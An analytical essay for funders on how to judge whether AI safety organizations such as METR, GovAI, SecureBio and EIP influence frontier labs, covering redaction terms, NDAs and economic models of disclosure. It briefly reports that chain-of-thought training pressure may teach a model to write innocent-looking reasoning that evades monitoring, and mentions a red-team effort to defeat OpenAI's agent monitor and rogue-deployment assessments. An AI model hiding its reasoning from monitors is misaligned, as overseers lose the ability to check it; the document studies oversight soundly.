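METR negotiated better terms for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report. It first wrote a private report for each participating company (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI). The companies then decided which non-public details METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report that METR wrote afterward. METR called these terms a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements.

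The companies could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It describes this as a subjective judgment, and it did not note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims, and avoided comparing companies. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

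The most consequential concession let a company leave the pilot at any time before it approved the release of any information, and METR would not tell the public that it had taken part. Because the private report came first, a company could read METR's assessment of its safeguards and then decide whether to appear in the public report.

Suppose six companies had joined and METR's private reports found weak safeguards at two of them. If those two left, readers would see four companies with adequate safeguards and have no reason to suspect that others had taken part. METR's redaction statement would still be accurate, because it covers only the companies that took part to the end. If two of the stronger companies left instead, perhaps for unrelated reasons, readers would overestimate how common weak safeguards were. But a company with a bad private report has more reason to leave, so the public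 report is more likely to overstate the labs' safety than to understate it.

This matters more for catastrophic risk than for, say, a survey of working conditions. If rogue agents need only one badly defended company to do serious damage, readers most need to know about the company with the strongest incentive to leave. METR concluded that agents could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust, but that conclusion applies to the four companies that stayed and can't safely be extended to the whole industry.

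The distortion was probably small in this case, because the four companies are among the largest developers and leaving out most of the others wouldn't change the picture much. The option to leave may also have persuaded some of them to join, and a report on four companies is much more useful than a report on one, even though the four could have withdrawn. Withdrawals would also be easier to notice if METR repeated the exercise, as it tentatively planned to do in late 2026. Readers would see that a company in the first report was missing from the second, though they wouldn't know whether it had withdrawn or had declined to take part.

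Companies that withdraw pose a further problem for a funder interested in METR's influence. Suppose a company read a damning private report, withdrew, and spent the next month repairing its monitoring. That report might be METR's most valuable work of the year, but its donors would never hear of it. They also wouldn't hear if the company withdrew and changed nothing. METR could hardly tell them even that one company had left, since people would immediately start guessing which. It also couldn't announce that nobody had left in the years when that was true, because its silence in other years would then reveal a departure. Its staff never confirm a lack of access for the same reason.

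### Published conclusions with hidden evidence

In the autumn of 2026, METR gained more freedom to state its conclusions, but the public saw much less of the evidence. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to a German translation of METR's redaction summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information, and it could publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without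 revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful in reaching its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

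Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. The argument is serious, but outsiders can't judge how much the details would help a competitor without seeing them.

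Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire review in March, but only one phrase was kept from the public. In the autumn, Anthropic had to let METR publish its conclusions, but most of the best evidence was kept from the public, probably because METR had seen far more sensitive material, including data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Funders who want an organization to get deeper access to labs should probably expect to see a smaller share of what it learns.

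METR read both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026. It wrote, in a passage KSL quotes, that the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Readers therefore know in which direction to correct their impression, though not by how much. This is more informative than a redaction statement that covers only whether the missing material was important.

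### Whether the lab changed anything

Even the frankest of these publications shows only that a lab gave METR access and let it speak candidly. To see whether METR influenced the lab, a funder needs to know what the lab did next, which METR's publications mostly don't cover.

Published reviews contain some evidence that labs changed their own documents. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. According to METR, Anthropic had dealt with many of its criticisms before publication. METR also raised some new issues, so the difference between the two counts is not the number Anthropic fixed. When a lab fixes problems raised in a private draft, fewer criticisms remain in the published review, so a funder who reads only the final version could mistake an influential reviewer for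 one that found little to criticize.

METR addressed this in its 2026 reviews by publishing two versions of each, one assessing Anthropic's original report and one accounting for Anthropic's revisions. In the March review of the sabotage report, two significant and six minor issues disappeared between the versions. In the May review, one significant and one minor issue disappeared because METR expected Anthropic to correct them. One of these was the miscounted survey answer. A funder can compare the versions to see which passages Anthropic revised, or was about to revise, after METR objected. However, METR also withdrew or downgraded several criticisms in March because Anthropic privately gave it more information, and Anthropic may not have changed anything in those cases.

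In a 2025 exchange about more than wording, METR asked Anthropic how far its training had rewarded or penalized what Claude wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it answers. A model trained this way may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report.

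Anthropic discovered something about its own models after METR asked a question. METR also originally proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and noted by October that the company had suggested steps in that direction for future models. This is about the clearest sign of influence in METR's reviews, but it isn't conclusive, because a team of Anthropic's own staff was reviewing the same report and might have asked the same question a few weeks later.

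Funders can also look for signs that labs have followed METR's specific recommendations. In March 2026, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10% coverage to closer to 100%. If a later Anthropic report gives a much higher figure, the timing would be consistent with METR's influence, although Anthropic might already have been planning the increase.

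## Private advice that leaves no public trace

When an adviser makes a suggestion on a video call and the lab changes its plans, funders usually have no record to look up. By contrast, they can read METR's recommendation to Anthropic about monitoring Claude Code because METR published it.

### Why advice is harder to see than a test result

A test produces a score or a list of vulnerabilities that the lab could release later, but advice may produce nothing in writing. The director of GovAI, a London research organization that studies AI governance, wrote in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that its researchers had received a growing number of requests for expert input, some from AI companies writing their safety and security policies. Researchers may answer such a request in an hour's conversation, which would not appear in a list of publications.

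Advice also gets mixed up with arguments a lab's staff are already having. Suppose a safety team has spent six months asking for outsiders to check the lab's security before each release, and management has refused. An adviser then mentions to the head of research that two competitors already pay for such checks, and management agrees. The adviser supplied the argument that worked, but the safety team had done most of the persuading and the competitors had set the precedent. The head of research may sincerely remember the checks as her own idea.

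Even a lab that wants to be open has little reason to record who suggested what. An adviser who says "we persuaded them" implies that the lab's original plan was worse, which is why Future Matters warned that claiming credit can destroy relationships. Some advisers also have a commercial reason to be tactful. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, licenses its tests to several frontier labs, so the labs it advises are also its customers.

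Contracts are only one reason this advice stays private. In February 2025, GovAI hosted a closed reception in Paris on improving labs' safety frameworks, a type of policy METR helped propose in 2023. The event followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. If a lab later used a remark from the reception in its framework, the people who heard it could not tell a funder who had made it, even if they had signed nothing.

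In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) to supporters, METR named Anthropic and OpenAI when it described its reviews of their work, but on policy advice it wrote only that it had "continued to support AI companies" in developing their safety policies. METR didn't attribute the omission to a contract, and its own confidentiality rules would be enough to explain it. GovAI also gave no contractual reason for leaving out company names. Some of these organizations may still have signed NDAs, so a funder would have to ask to find out.

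### A claim about an unnamed lab

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) had "scored some big wins", including that it "helped improve safety practices at a major AI lab". EIP is a nonprofit that works on AI governance and advises philanthropists. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, said he had confirmed this from private information but had been asked to keep the details confidential.

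This gives a donor more than EIP's own word, because someone outside the organization looked at some evidence and said under his own name that he thought the result was important. He also gave EIP his highest confidence rating, which in his guide means he knows enough to be sure an organization is at least a good pick.

The wording is otherwise vague. "Safety practices" could mean a rule about who may copy a model's weights or a paragraph in a policy document. "Helped" might mean that EIP thought of the change or that it was one of ten groups asking for it. Mowshowitz didn't date the change, so a donor can't tell whether EIP's current staff and plans produced it. He also didn't say whether his private information came from the lab or from EIP, which would have had an interest in how he saw the change.

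He also didn't say who had asked him to keep quiet. If EIP asked, a donor could privately press EIP for more. If the lab asked, EIP may have nothing more to give. As it stands, the funder sees no evidence that could prove the claim false.

Mowshowitz referred readers to a Founders Pledge write-up for the work that EIP can discuss. Founders Pledge says EIP's AI work aims to influence important institutions, including big technology companies and governments. According to its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, Founders Pledge paid for four small EIP pilot projects exploring ways to improve attitudes to AI safety inside such companies. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $400,000 over two years for EIP's fundraising, philanthropic advice, research and outreach on AI governance. The claim therefore fits EIP's public plans to change how technology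 companies think about safety, but those plans don't show whether any of the pilots succeeded. A donor could reasonably ask EIP whether the improvement at the lab came from one of the pilots, since the answer wouldn't identify the lab.

Other entries in the guide rely on private knowledge too. Mowshowitz wrote that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had improved matters partly in non-public ways, only some of which he knew about. He had "private reasons to believe" that the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, had been effective. Both organizations work mainly on government policy, so neither entry is evidence of influence on a lab.

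The guide also covers the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for laws requiring labs to adopt safety and security protocols. Mowshowitz had worked with the group and wrote that "they've got results". He didn't mention a lab or confidential details. But Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites his review for the claim that the Secure AI Project achieved "big wins", including better safety practices at a major AI lab, and that the details are confidential. He made that claim about a different organization, EIP.

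The mistake was easy to make and is hard to notice because a claim that names no lab, date or rule could fit almost any organization in the field. If Mowshowitz had written that EIP persuaded a particular company to publish a particular rule in March, a reader who knew the Secure AI Project's work would probably have noticed the error. Donors who read only the wiki could now credit the Secure AI Project with a success that nobody has claimed for it, and neither organization could give the full facts without discussing the lab.

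### From vague wording to checkable wording

Organizations are usually more careful than that in their own reports, and some claim very little. GovAI wrote that in 2025 it "provided feedback on frameworks" to frontier AI companies. Like METR's line about supporting companies, this describes an activity without saying whether it had any effect. The wording is honest, but a donor shouldn't infer influence from it.

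These lines can also disappear without explanation. METR's *Progress Report December–February 2026* contains no statement about advice to labs on their policies. METR may have stopped advising them for three months, had nothing new to report, or decided to leave the subject out. Donors who compare the two reports can't tell which.

Mueller and Donoughe (2026) wrote in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio gave labs training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics. A lab can use such lists to remove text from a model's training data, so that the model never acquires the knowledge. Mueller and Donoughe wrote that this work was "directly fed into the design of several frontier models", but they didn't name the labs or the models.

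A donor can check part of this. OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss model card that it had filtered out certain harmful data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects before training. That shows one lab does this kind of filtering. OpenAI didn't say whose lists it used, so the card neither supports nor undermines SecureBio's claim.

Mueller and Donoughe also wrote that model cards or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had cited SecureBio's tests. The donor can easily check this because the documents are public. The gpt-oss card, for instance, reports scores on 350 virology questions from SecureBio. But a citation proves only that a lab used the test, which may not have affected its decision to release the model. If labs really used SecureBio's filtering lists, that was a stronger influence because it changed what the models know, but the donor has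 to take their use on trust.

The table ranks wordings of this kind from vague to checkable.

| What the claim specifies | Example | What a donor can check |
|---|---|---|
| No lab and no particular change | Mowshowitz on EIP and "safety practices" | Only how reliable Mowshowitz is |
| An activity, with no lab named | GovAI on feedback about frameworks | Whether GovAI's published research on frameworks is any good |
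| A contribution, with no lab named | Mueller and Donoughe on filtering lists | Whether any lab reports filtering such data |
| A named lab, with no change claimed | METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) on testing GPT-5 | That the work took place |
| A named lab and its use of the work | Mueller and Donoughe on citations of SecureBio's tests | The labs' own documents |
| A named lab and a dated change | METR's account of how Anthropic corrected its 2025 report after METR's questions | That the text changed, and METR's version of why |
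| A named change that the lab confirms | METR's gpt-oss review and OpenAI's model card | Both sides' accounts, and where they disagree |

The ranking reflects how much a donor can verify. A claim that can be checked can still describe a trivial change, and EIP may have achieved more at its unnamed lab than METR did with gpt-oss.

### OpenAI's answer to METR on gpt-oss

The gpt-oss review is the clearest public example of advice to a lab together with the lab's reply. METR sorted its 17 recommendations into categories and counted how many OpenAI had carried out:

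| Type of recommendation | Carried out | Of which urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's dangerous abilities | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 0 of 1 | none made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI was much more willing to improve experiments it was already running than to add new ones. This may be because of its limit of 14 business days, or because its staff found the requests for new tests less convincing.

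OpenAI's model card also lists the recommendations it rejected, which advisers' annual reports rarely include. OpenAI received 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, and acted on 11. It rejected three that reviewers had marked as urgent, and gave its reasons. One reviewer wanted every test to use a technique that runs the model several times and keeps the best attempt. OpenAI replied that it had already done some of this and expected little from the rest. Another recommendation was to drop the biology test ProtocolQA from the criteria for calling a model dangerous. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap.

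The card doesn't identify who made each recommendation, which limits what SecureBio's donors can learn from it. One of the changes was to update a virology test to its latest version. SecureBio wrote the test, so it may well have asked for the update, but the card doesn't confirm this. Donors also can't work out the other reviewers' share by subtracting METR's recommendations from the total. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made five, but OpenAI counted 12 urgent items and METR had marked only six, which would leave six urgent items for the other two. The reviewers' lists probably overlapped. METR's donors can learn more only because METR published its own list.

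The two records also disagree about METR's most important request, which was for clear criteria for deciding that a model has reached "High" capability, the level in OpenAI's safety policy that triggers stronger safeguards. In the model card, OpenAI listed this recommendation as implemented and wrote that it had clarified the criteria. METR counted the request as only partially addressed because OpenAI still hadn't published the criteria. OpenAI told METR that it decides by a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it didn't share them.

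Because the model card and METR's account are both public, a donor can see that OpenAI made several changes to its experiments but conceded much less on how it decides that a model is dangerous. From the model card alone, the donor would have concluded that METR got its way. If METR had said otherwise only in a private grant report, a donor who saw only that report would have had to take METR's word for it.

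METR published all this under an NDA that gave OpenAI a right of approval, so an NDA doesn't necessarily rule out a detailed account of advice. OpenAI did ask for one material cut. METR had compared the published research paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to the request for criteria, and it removed the comparison because OpenAI treats the content of drafts as confidential. METR reported that its conclusions stayed the same, but a comparison of the text before and after the advice would have given donors about the best evidence of influence there is.

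### Whether discretion is worth the cost

Advisers have good reasons to keep quiet. Lab employees will show half-finished plans only to people they trust not to talk about them, and an adviser who sees a plan early can still change it. Managers also find it easier to accept a suggestion if they can present it as their own decision. An adviser who needs public credit has to spend effort on changes that can be announced, though a dull change to who can use which computers may prevent more harm.

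In a related argument about donors, Mowshowitz thinks that people become much less productive when they constantly have to justify their work to others. He also argues that good opportunities that are easy to explain have probably been funded already, so donors who privately know of less obvious work should be especially keen to support it. If every funder insisted on claims from the bottom rows of the table, organizations would have a strong incentive to do more formal reviews and less quiet advising, whether or not the reviews did more good.

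Besides leaving the donor uncertain, secrecy lets a lab privately reverse a change it made on an adviser's recommendation. Suppose a company agrees in January that its safety team can block a release, then drops the rule in June because a competitor is about to launch. If the rule was never public, nobody outside can object, and the adviser who persuaded the company to adopt it may not hear that it is gone. Secrecy also prevents other safety organizations from learning which arguments work on labs.

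Speaking openly may harm an adviser less than many fear. In October 2025, METR publicly criticized OpenAI for not publishing its thresholds. In November, METR published its pre-release tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A year later, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents, according to METR's *Updates* page. OpenAI evidently didn't end the relationship over the criticism.

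METR's experience is a weak guide to what would happen to other groups, however. METR is well known, labs benefit from citing it, and it has admitted to softening its reports to keep their goodwill. A two-person group whose influence rests on one friendship inside a lab has more to lose. The evidence also comes from formal reviews, which everyone expected METR to write up. Discretion seems easiest to defend while a lab is still deciding, and for who said what in a private meeting. It is harder to defend once the lab has published the change, because the adviser would then reveal little except its own role.

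### Lessons from political advocacy

Foundations that fund political advocacy have dealt with a similar problem for decades, since much lobbying happens out of sight. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two large American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Both spent years building coalitions and winning over businesses. Congress passed the health law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. They also warned that many groups present themselves as the decisive force behind any new law, though no success is the work of a single organization.

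In "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy," Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt concluded that funders should spend less effort evaluating acts of advocacy and more evaluating the advocates, asking whether an organization hires able people, gathers good information, and adapts when circumstances change. Staff at many conservative foundations did this by reading what their grantees wrote instead of demanding statistics and long reports. A funder of GovAI could likewise read its published research on safety frameworks and ask whether a lab that followed it would be safer.

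Teles and Schmitt also recommended finding out what an organization's peers think of it, but noted that rivals for the same money may be too harsh, friends may be too generous, and people in a network tend to be frank only with those they already trust. They compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who reads official reports knowing that they have gaps, talks to insiders of varying honesty, and can learn something even from a lie. A funder following this approach would weigh Mowshowitz's statement about EIP alongside EIP's pilot projects and any changes in the labs' published policies.

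*Assessing Advocacy*, an article in the same journal, Stanford Social Innovation Review, offered a framework of nine conditions to strengthen expert judgment of a campaign, including effective champions and favorable timing. These two conditions also apply well to labs. An adviser with an ally who can get a decision made, and who sends a memo while the lab is rewriting its policy, has a better chance of influencing it than one who sends the same memo to a general inbox a month after the new policy comes out.

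In a later interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates have to keep the gun loaded, but chance mostly decides when it fires, so people read too much into political victories. A confirmed success at a lab can mislead in the same way, because the adviser may have made a poor case in a week when an embarrassing incident had already persuaded the lab's managers.

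Political funders can judge their past choices more easily than funders of private advice to labs can. When Congress passes a law, everyone can read it, and a foundation can look back after ten years and see whether the advocates it trusted were on the winning side. Teles and Schmitt want funders to rely on trained judgment and to spread their money over many bets, a few of which will succeed. Both methods depend on eventually finding out which bets succeeded. A funder who backs an ineffective adviser to a lab may never find out, and so may repeat the mistake with the next adviser.

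## What a funder can infer from silence and from uncheckable claims

A funder may never find out whether private advice worked, so it has to judge an organization by what the organization says before the grant. Some organizations can prove that they changed a lab's plans, some say nothing on the subject, and others make claims the funder can't check, such as "we have influence we cannot describe". In the early 1980s, economists studied buyers facing sellers who knew more than they did, and worked out when a buyer should treat silence as bad news and when an unsupported claim deserves belief. Their answers depend on assumptions, some of which don't hold under an NDA.

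### When organizations can prove their influence for free

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and claim their money back.

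A seller with 100 apples in a box will say so. Buyers then know that anyone who hasn't said "100" has at most 99, so a seller with 99 gains by saying "99". The same reasoning applies to each lower number, down to an empty box. Buyers end up assuming that "at least six" means exactly six and that silence means no apples. Economists call this unraveling. It doesn't require competition. Grossman proved it for a monopolist who sells once to strangers and so has the strongest reason to mislead them.

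Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a model of a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer reacts to any gap with "extreme skepticism", assuming the missing data is as bad as it could be, so the salesman does best to reveal everything that matters.

Every salesman can get at least what his product deserves by revealing all his data. Rational buyers don't overrate products on average, so if they overrated one product, they would have to underrate another, and its salesman would reveal his data. Therefore no salesman can get more than his product deserves.

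If safety organizations were in this position, funders could treat a silent organization as one without influence. But an organization under an NDA can't reveal all its data, so it can't ensure that it gets the credit it deserves, and the proof fails at the first step. Milgrom also assumed that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He acknowledged that this was extreme and suggested, but did not pursue, a model in which the buyer can't tell how much the salesman knows. A funder is in that buyer's situation whenever an organization's contract might bar it from disclosing its successes.

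In Milgrom's second model, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports his best ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A funder could normally read a grant application with room for three achievements in the same way. If the organization has signed an NDA, however, its greatest achievement may be the one it had to leave out, so the funder can no longer assume that the missing achievements are no better than the weakest one listed.

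### How contracts change the meaning of silence

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about facts whose disclosure would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One reason is that investors don't know whether a manager has any news. Managers with good enough news announce it, while managers with bad news keep quiet, and investors can't tell them from managers with no news. Investors therefore mark down a silent company, but less than they would if they knew its manager was hiding something.

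Dye's innocent managers are silent because they have nothing to tell, whereas an innocent safety organization may have a great deal to tell but be barred by an NDA from telling it. The effect on the funder is similar, because the funder can't distinguish organizations that can't speak from those with nothing to say.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters. Nobody has measured the real ones. Imagine 1,000 safety organizations, of which 300 have really influenced a lab. Before hearing anything, a funder should therefore give each organization a 30% chance of having influence. Contracts bar 180 of the 300, or 60%, from speaking, and the other 120 prove their influence. The 700 organizations without influence have nothing to prove, so 880 organizations are silent. Of these, 180 have influence:

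0.18 / (0.18 + 0.70) = 0.18 / 0.88, or about 20%.

Silence still lowers the funder's estimate, from 30% to 20%, but it is much weaker evidence than in Grossman's market. If contracts barred none of the influential organizations from disclosing their influence, the estimate would fall to zero. If they barred 90%, it would fall to about 28%. If they barred all of them, it would stay at 30%.

The funder gives each silent organization a 20% chance of being influential. This is right on average but wrong for every organization, because 180 of them are influential and the other 700 are not. The NDAs therefore shift credit from the influential organizations to the others.

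A funder can improve the estimate by asking each organization that offers no proof whether a contract prevents it from doing so. Suppose contracts also bar 60% of the organizations without influence, or 420 of them. Then 180 of the 600 barred organizations have influence, so a "yes" raises the estimate to the original 30%. A "no" lowers it to zero, because in this example every organization that has influence and is free to speak offers proof.

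The answer is less useful if organizations without influence sign restrictive contracts more readily, perhaps because they lose nothing by signing. If contracts barred 80% of the organizations without influence, a barred organization would have a 24% chance of having influence. The funder also needs proof that the contract exists, but OpenAI's published supplier wording treats the terms as confidential.

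Silence also becomes stronger evidence against influence as confidentiality terms expire. Some of OpenAI's agreements end confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. If half of the 180 barred organizations could speak after two years and then proved their influence, 790 organizations would still be silent, and 90 of them would have influence. The funder's estimate of the chance that a silent organization has influence would fall from 20% to about 11%. A donor who accepted "we can't talk about it yet" in 2026 should be more skeptical of the same answer in 2028, unless the organization can explain why the restriction still applies.

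*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model and describes a way to catch a manager who has been withholding information. If investors learn bad news from another source and the manager then produces information showing that things are less bad than they feared, the manager probably had that information all along. Suppose a newspaper reports that a lab has ignored its outside advisers, and the next day an adviser shows its donors an old email in which the lab accepts a recommendation. Unless the lab has just given permission, the adviser was apparently free to show the email earlier and chose not to, so its donors should read its future silences with more suspicion.

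### When speaking is possible but expensive

Some organizations could legally prove their influence but would lose a lab's trust by doing so. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 economic model covers this case. As Richardson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the model adds a fixed cost to disclosure, so managers reveal news that is good enough to be worth the cost and keep quiet about the rest. The higher the cost, the better the news must be before they reveal it.

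To see how the threshold arises, suppose an organization's influence is worth between $0 and $1 million to a funder, with all values equally likely. Suppose also that claiming credit costs the organization $200,000 in lost access to the lab. These figures are also illustrative.

1. The funder begins by valuing a silent organization at the average, $500,000. Only organizations worth more than $700,000 gain by speaking.
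2. The funder realizes that silent organizations are worth at most $700,000 and lowers its estimate to $350,000. Now organizations worth more than $550,000 speak.
3. The funder lowers its estimate again, more organizations speak, and the process stops at $400,000.

At that point the average silent organization is worth $200,000. An organization worth exactly $400,000 ends up with $200,000 whether it stays silent or speaks and pays the $200,000 cost. With no cost, the process would continue down to zero, as in Grossman's market. With a cost of $300,000 it would stop at $600,000, and with a cost of $500,000 or more no organization would speak.

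Discretion of this kind limits how much influence the organization can be hiding, because if the influence were large enough, the benefit of speaking would outweigh the damage. A contract sets no such limit, because it covers successes of any size. A funder should therefore expect less hidden influence from an organization that chooses not to speak than from one that can't. This assumes that speaking does the same damage however large the influence is. If a lab would tolerate a small boast but cut off an adviser who embarrassed it badly, the damage grows with the influence, and even a major success could stay hidden.

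Richardson also describes Verrecchia's later result that the threshold falls when the manager's information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more. An adviser with a dated memo and a written reply from the lab has more to lose by staying silent than one who only remembers a helpful conversation. So a funder should find discretion a somewhat less convincing reason for silence when an organization describes its private evidence as overwhelming.

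*Discretionary disclosures to risk-averse traders*, a later research note, showed that the share prices Verrecchia assumed for silent companies in his original model differ from the prices that traders in his market would set. The note recalculated the manager's strategy with the corrected prices.

In the example of 1,000 organizations, suppose that 30 of the 120 that have influence and are free to say so stay silent to protect their relationships. Then 210 of the 910 silent organizations have influence, or 23% instead of 20%. The funder can't tell which of the 210 chose to stay silent and which are barred from speaking.

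### What a free claim is worth

All these results apply to claims that can be proved. Grossman's example of a claim without proof is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". The patient can't check this, partly because "best" has no definite meaning. A funder can't check "We have influence we cannot describe" either, and an organization without influence could say it just as easily.

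*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies messages of this kind. An informed sender can tell a receiver anything, true or false, without penalty, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender reveals only a broad range within which the truth lies, though the range can be narrower when the two sides want more similar things. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in one of the paper's proofs, but the theorem itself was right.

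The same scale from nothing to $1 million shows why the ranges are so broad. Suppose a funder wants to give each organization a grant equal to the value of its influence, and each organization wants $100,000 more than that. If the funder believed exact figures, every organization would overstate its influence by $100,000, so the funder can't rely on them. The funder can believe organizations that report only whether their influence is worth more or less than $300,000.

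The funder answers the lower message with a grant of $150,000 and the higher one with $650,000, the midpoints of the two ranges. An organization whose influence is worth exactly $300,000 wants $400,000, and both grants miss that by $250,000, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Organizations with less influence do better with the lower message, and those with more do better with the higher one, so all of them tell the truth. But if each organization wanted $250,000 more than its influence was worth, the funder would learn nothing from any message.

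The calculation assumes that an organization minds getting too much money as well as too little. This could be true of a safety organization, because many of its staff share the funder's goal of fewer disasters and would rather see the money go to a better group than keep it for a useless project. But they also want to keep their jobs, and they tend to believe in their own work. An organization that wanted as much money as possible regardless of its influence would always send whichever message brought in the most. The calculation depends on how many organizations would pass up money to avoid misleading a donor, and nobody outside them knows.

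An NDA makes uncheckable claims more important by preventing an organization from showing evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes research on senders who can withhold information but can't lie (Grossman, Milgrom) from research on senders who can say anything without penalty (Crawford and Sobel). An organization that can show documents fits the first case. If it signs an NDA covering those documents, it moves to the second, and its claims become no more credible than anyone else's.

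In the running example, suppose 80% of the 180 barred organizations say "we have influence we cannot describe". That makes 144 true claims. How much a funder can infer from the claim depends on how many of the 700 organizations without influence also make it.

| Organizations without influence that make the claim (illustrative) | True claims among all claims | Chance that a claim is true | Chance that an organization has influence if it neither proves nor claims it |
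|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (70) | 144 of 214 | 67% | 5% |
| 40% (280) | 144 of 424 | 34% | 8% |
| 80% (560) | 144 of 704 | 20% | 20% |

The claim is strong evidence of influence if barred organizations with influence are eight times as likely to make it as organizations without influence, and weak evidence if they are twice as likely. If both are equally likely to make it, the funder's estimate stays at 20%, the same as it was from silence alone.

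The last column shows that organizations can be hurt by saying nothing. When most claims of influence are honest, silence is evidence against influence. For the 36 influential organizations that follow their NDAs too strictly to even hint at influence, the estimated chance that they have it falls from 20% to about 5%. The most scrupulous organizations suffer most, because a contract that prohibits naming the lab or revealing the relationship may also forbid saying "we have influence," which is already a partial disclosure.

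The starting estimate also matters. If 10% of organizations had influence instead of 30%, and the rest of the first row stayed the same, the claim would be true 35% of the time instead of 67%. Funders who disagree about whether to believe an organization may really disagree about how often outsiders influence labs, and they could argue about that directly.

### Why paying for the claim weakens it

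Suppose only 10% of the organizations without influence make the claim. A funder notices that two-thirds of the claims are true and decides to give $500,000 to every organization that makes one. Now an organization without influence loses $500,000 by admitting it. If the money leads 40% of them to make the claim, two-thirds of the claims are false. If it leads 80% to do so, the funder's policy has made the claim worthless as evidence.

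This can happen without much lying. Influence is hard to judge from the inside. An organization that attended a lab's workshop before the lab changed its policy may sincerely believe it caused the change, and a $500,000 grant makes that belief more attractive. Funding also affects which organizations survive. If a funder supports those that are quick to claim credit, they grow while more cautious groups shrink. After a few years, the field contains more organizations that are quick to claim credit, even if no individual has become less honest.

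The funder could protect itself by giving money only while claims are more likely true than false. In the example, that holds until about 21% of the organizations without influence make the claim, when false claims equal the 144 true ones. But the funder sees only the total. If it receives 300 claims, it can't tell whether 144 or 44 are true unless it already knows how many barred organizations had influence.

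In most fields, someone would eventually contradict a false claim. A lab knows whether an organization influenced it, but may never hear what that organization told a donor in a private report. If it does hear, it may prefer not to discuss its outside advisers. The confidentiality that stops honest organizations from proving their influence therefore also makes false claims hard to expose.

### How often someone would have to check

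Even occasional checks can restore the value of a claim, provided that a false one is costly to the organization that made it. Suppose for the moment that a trusted person can see the evidence behind some claims, picked at random. Let G be what an organization gains from a false claim that nobody catches, and L what it loses if someone does. If the chance of a check is p, a false claim is worth on average

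(1 − p) × G − p × L.

The expected gain from a false claim is zero when p = G / (G + L) and negative when the chance of a check is higher. If G is a grant of $0.5 million and L is $2 million in future grants that other funders would withhold, the threshold is 0.5 / 2.5, or 20%. On average, a false claim gains the organization $250,000 if the chance of a check is 10%, and loses it $250,000 if the chance is 30%. These amounts are illustrative, like the others.

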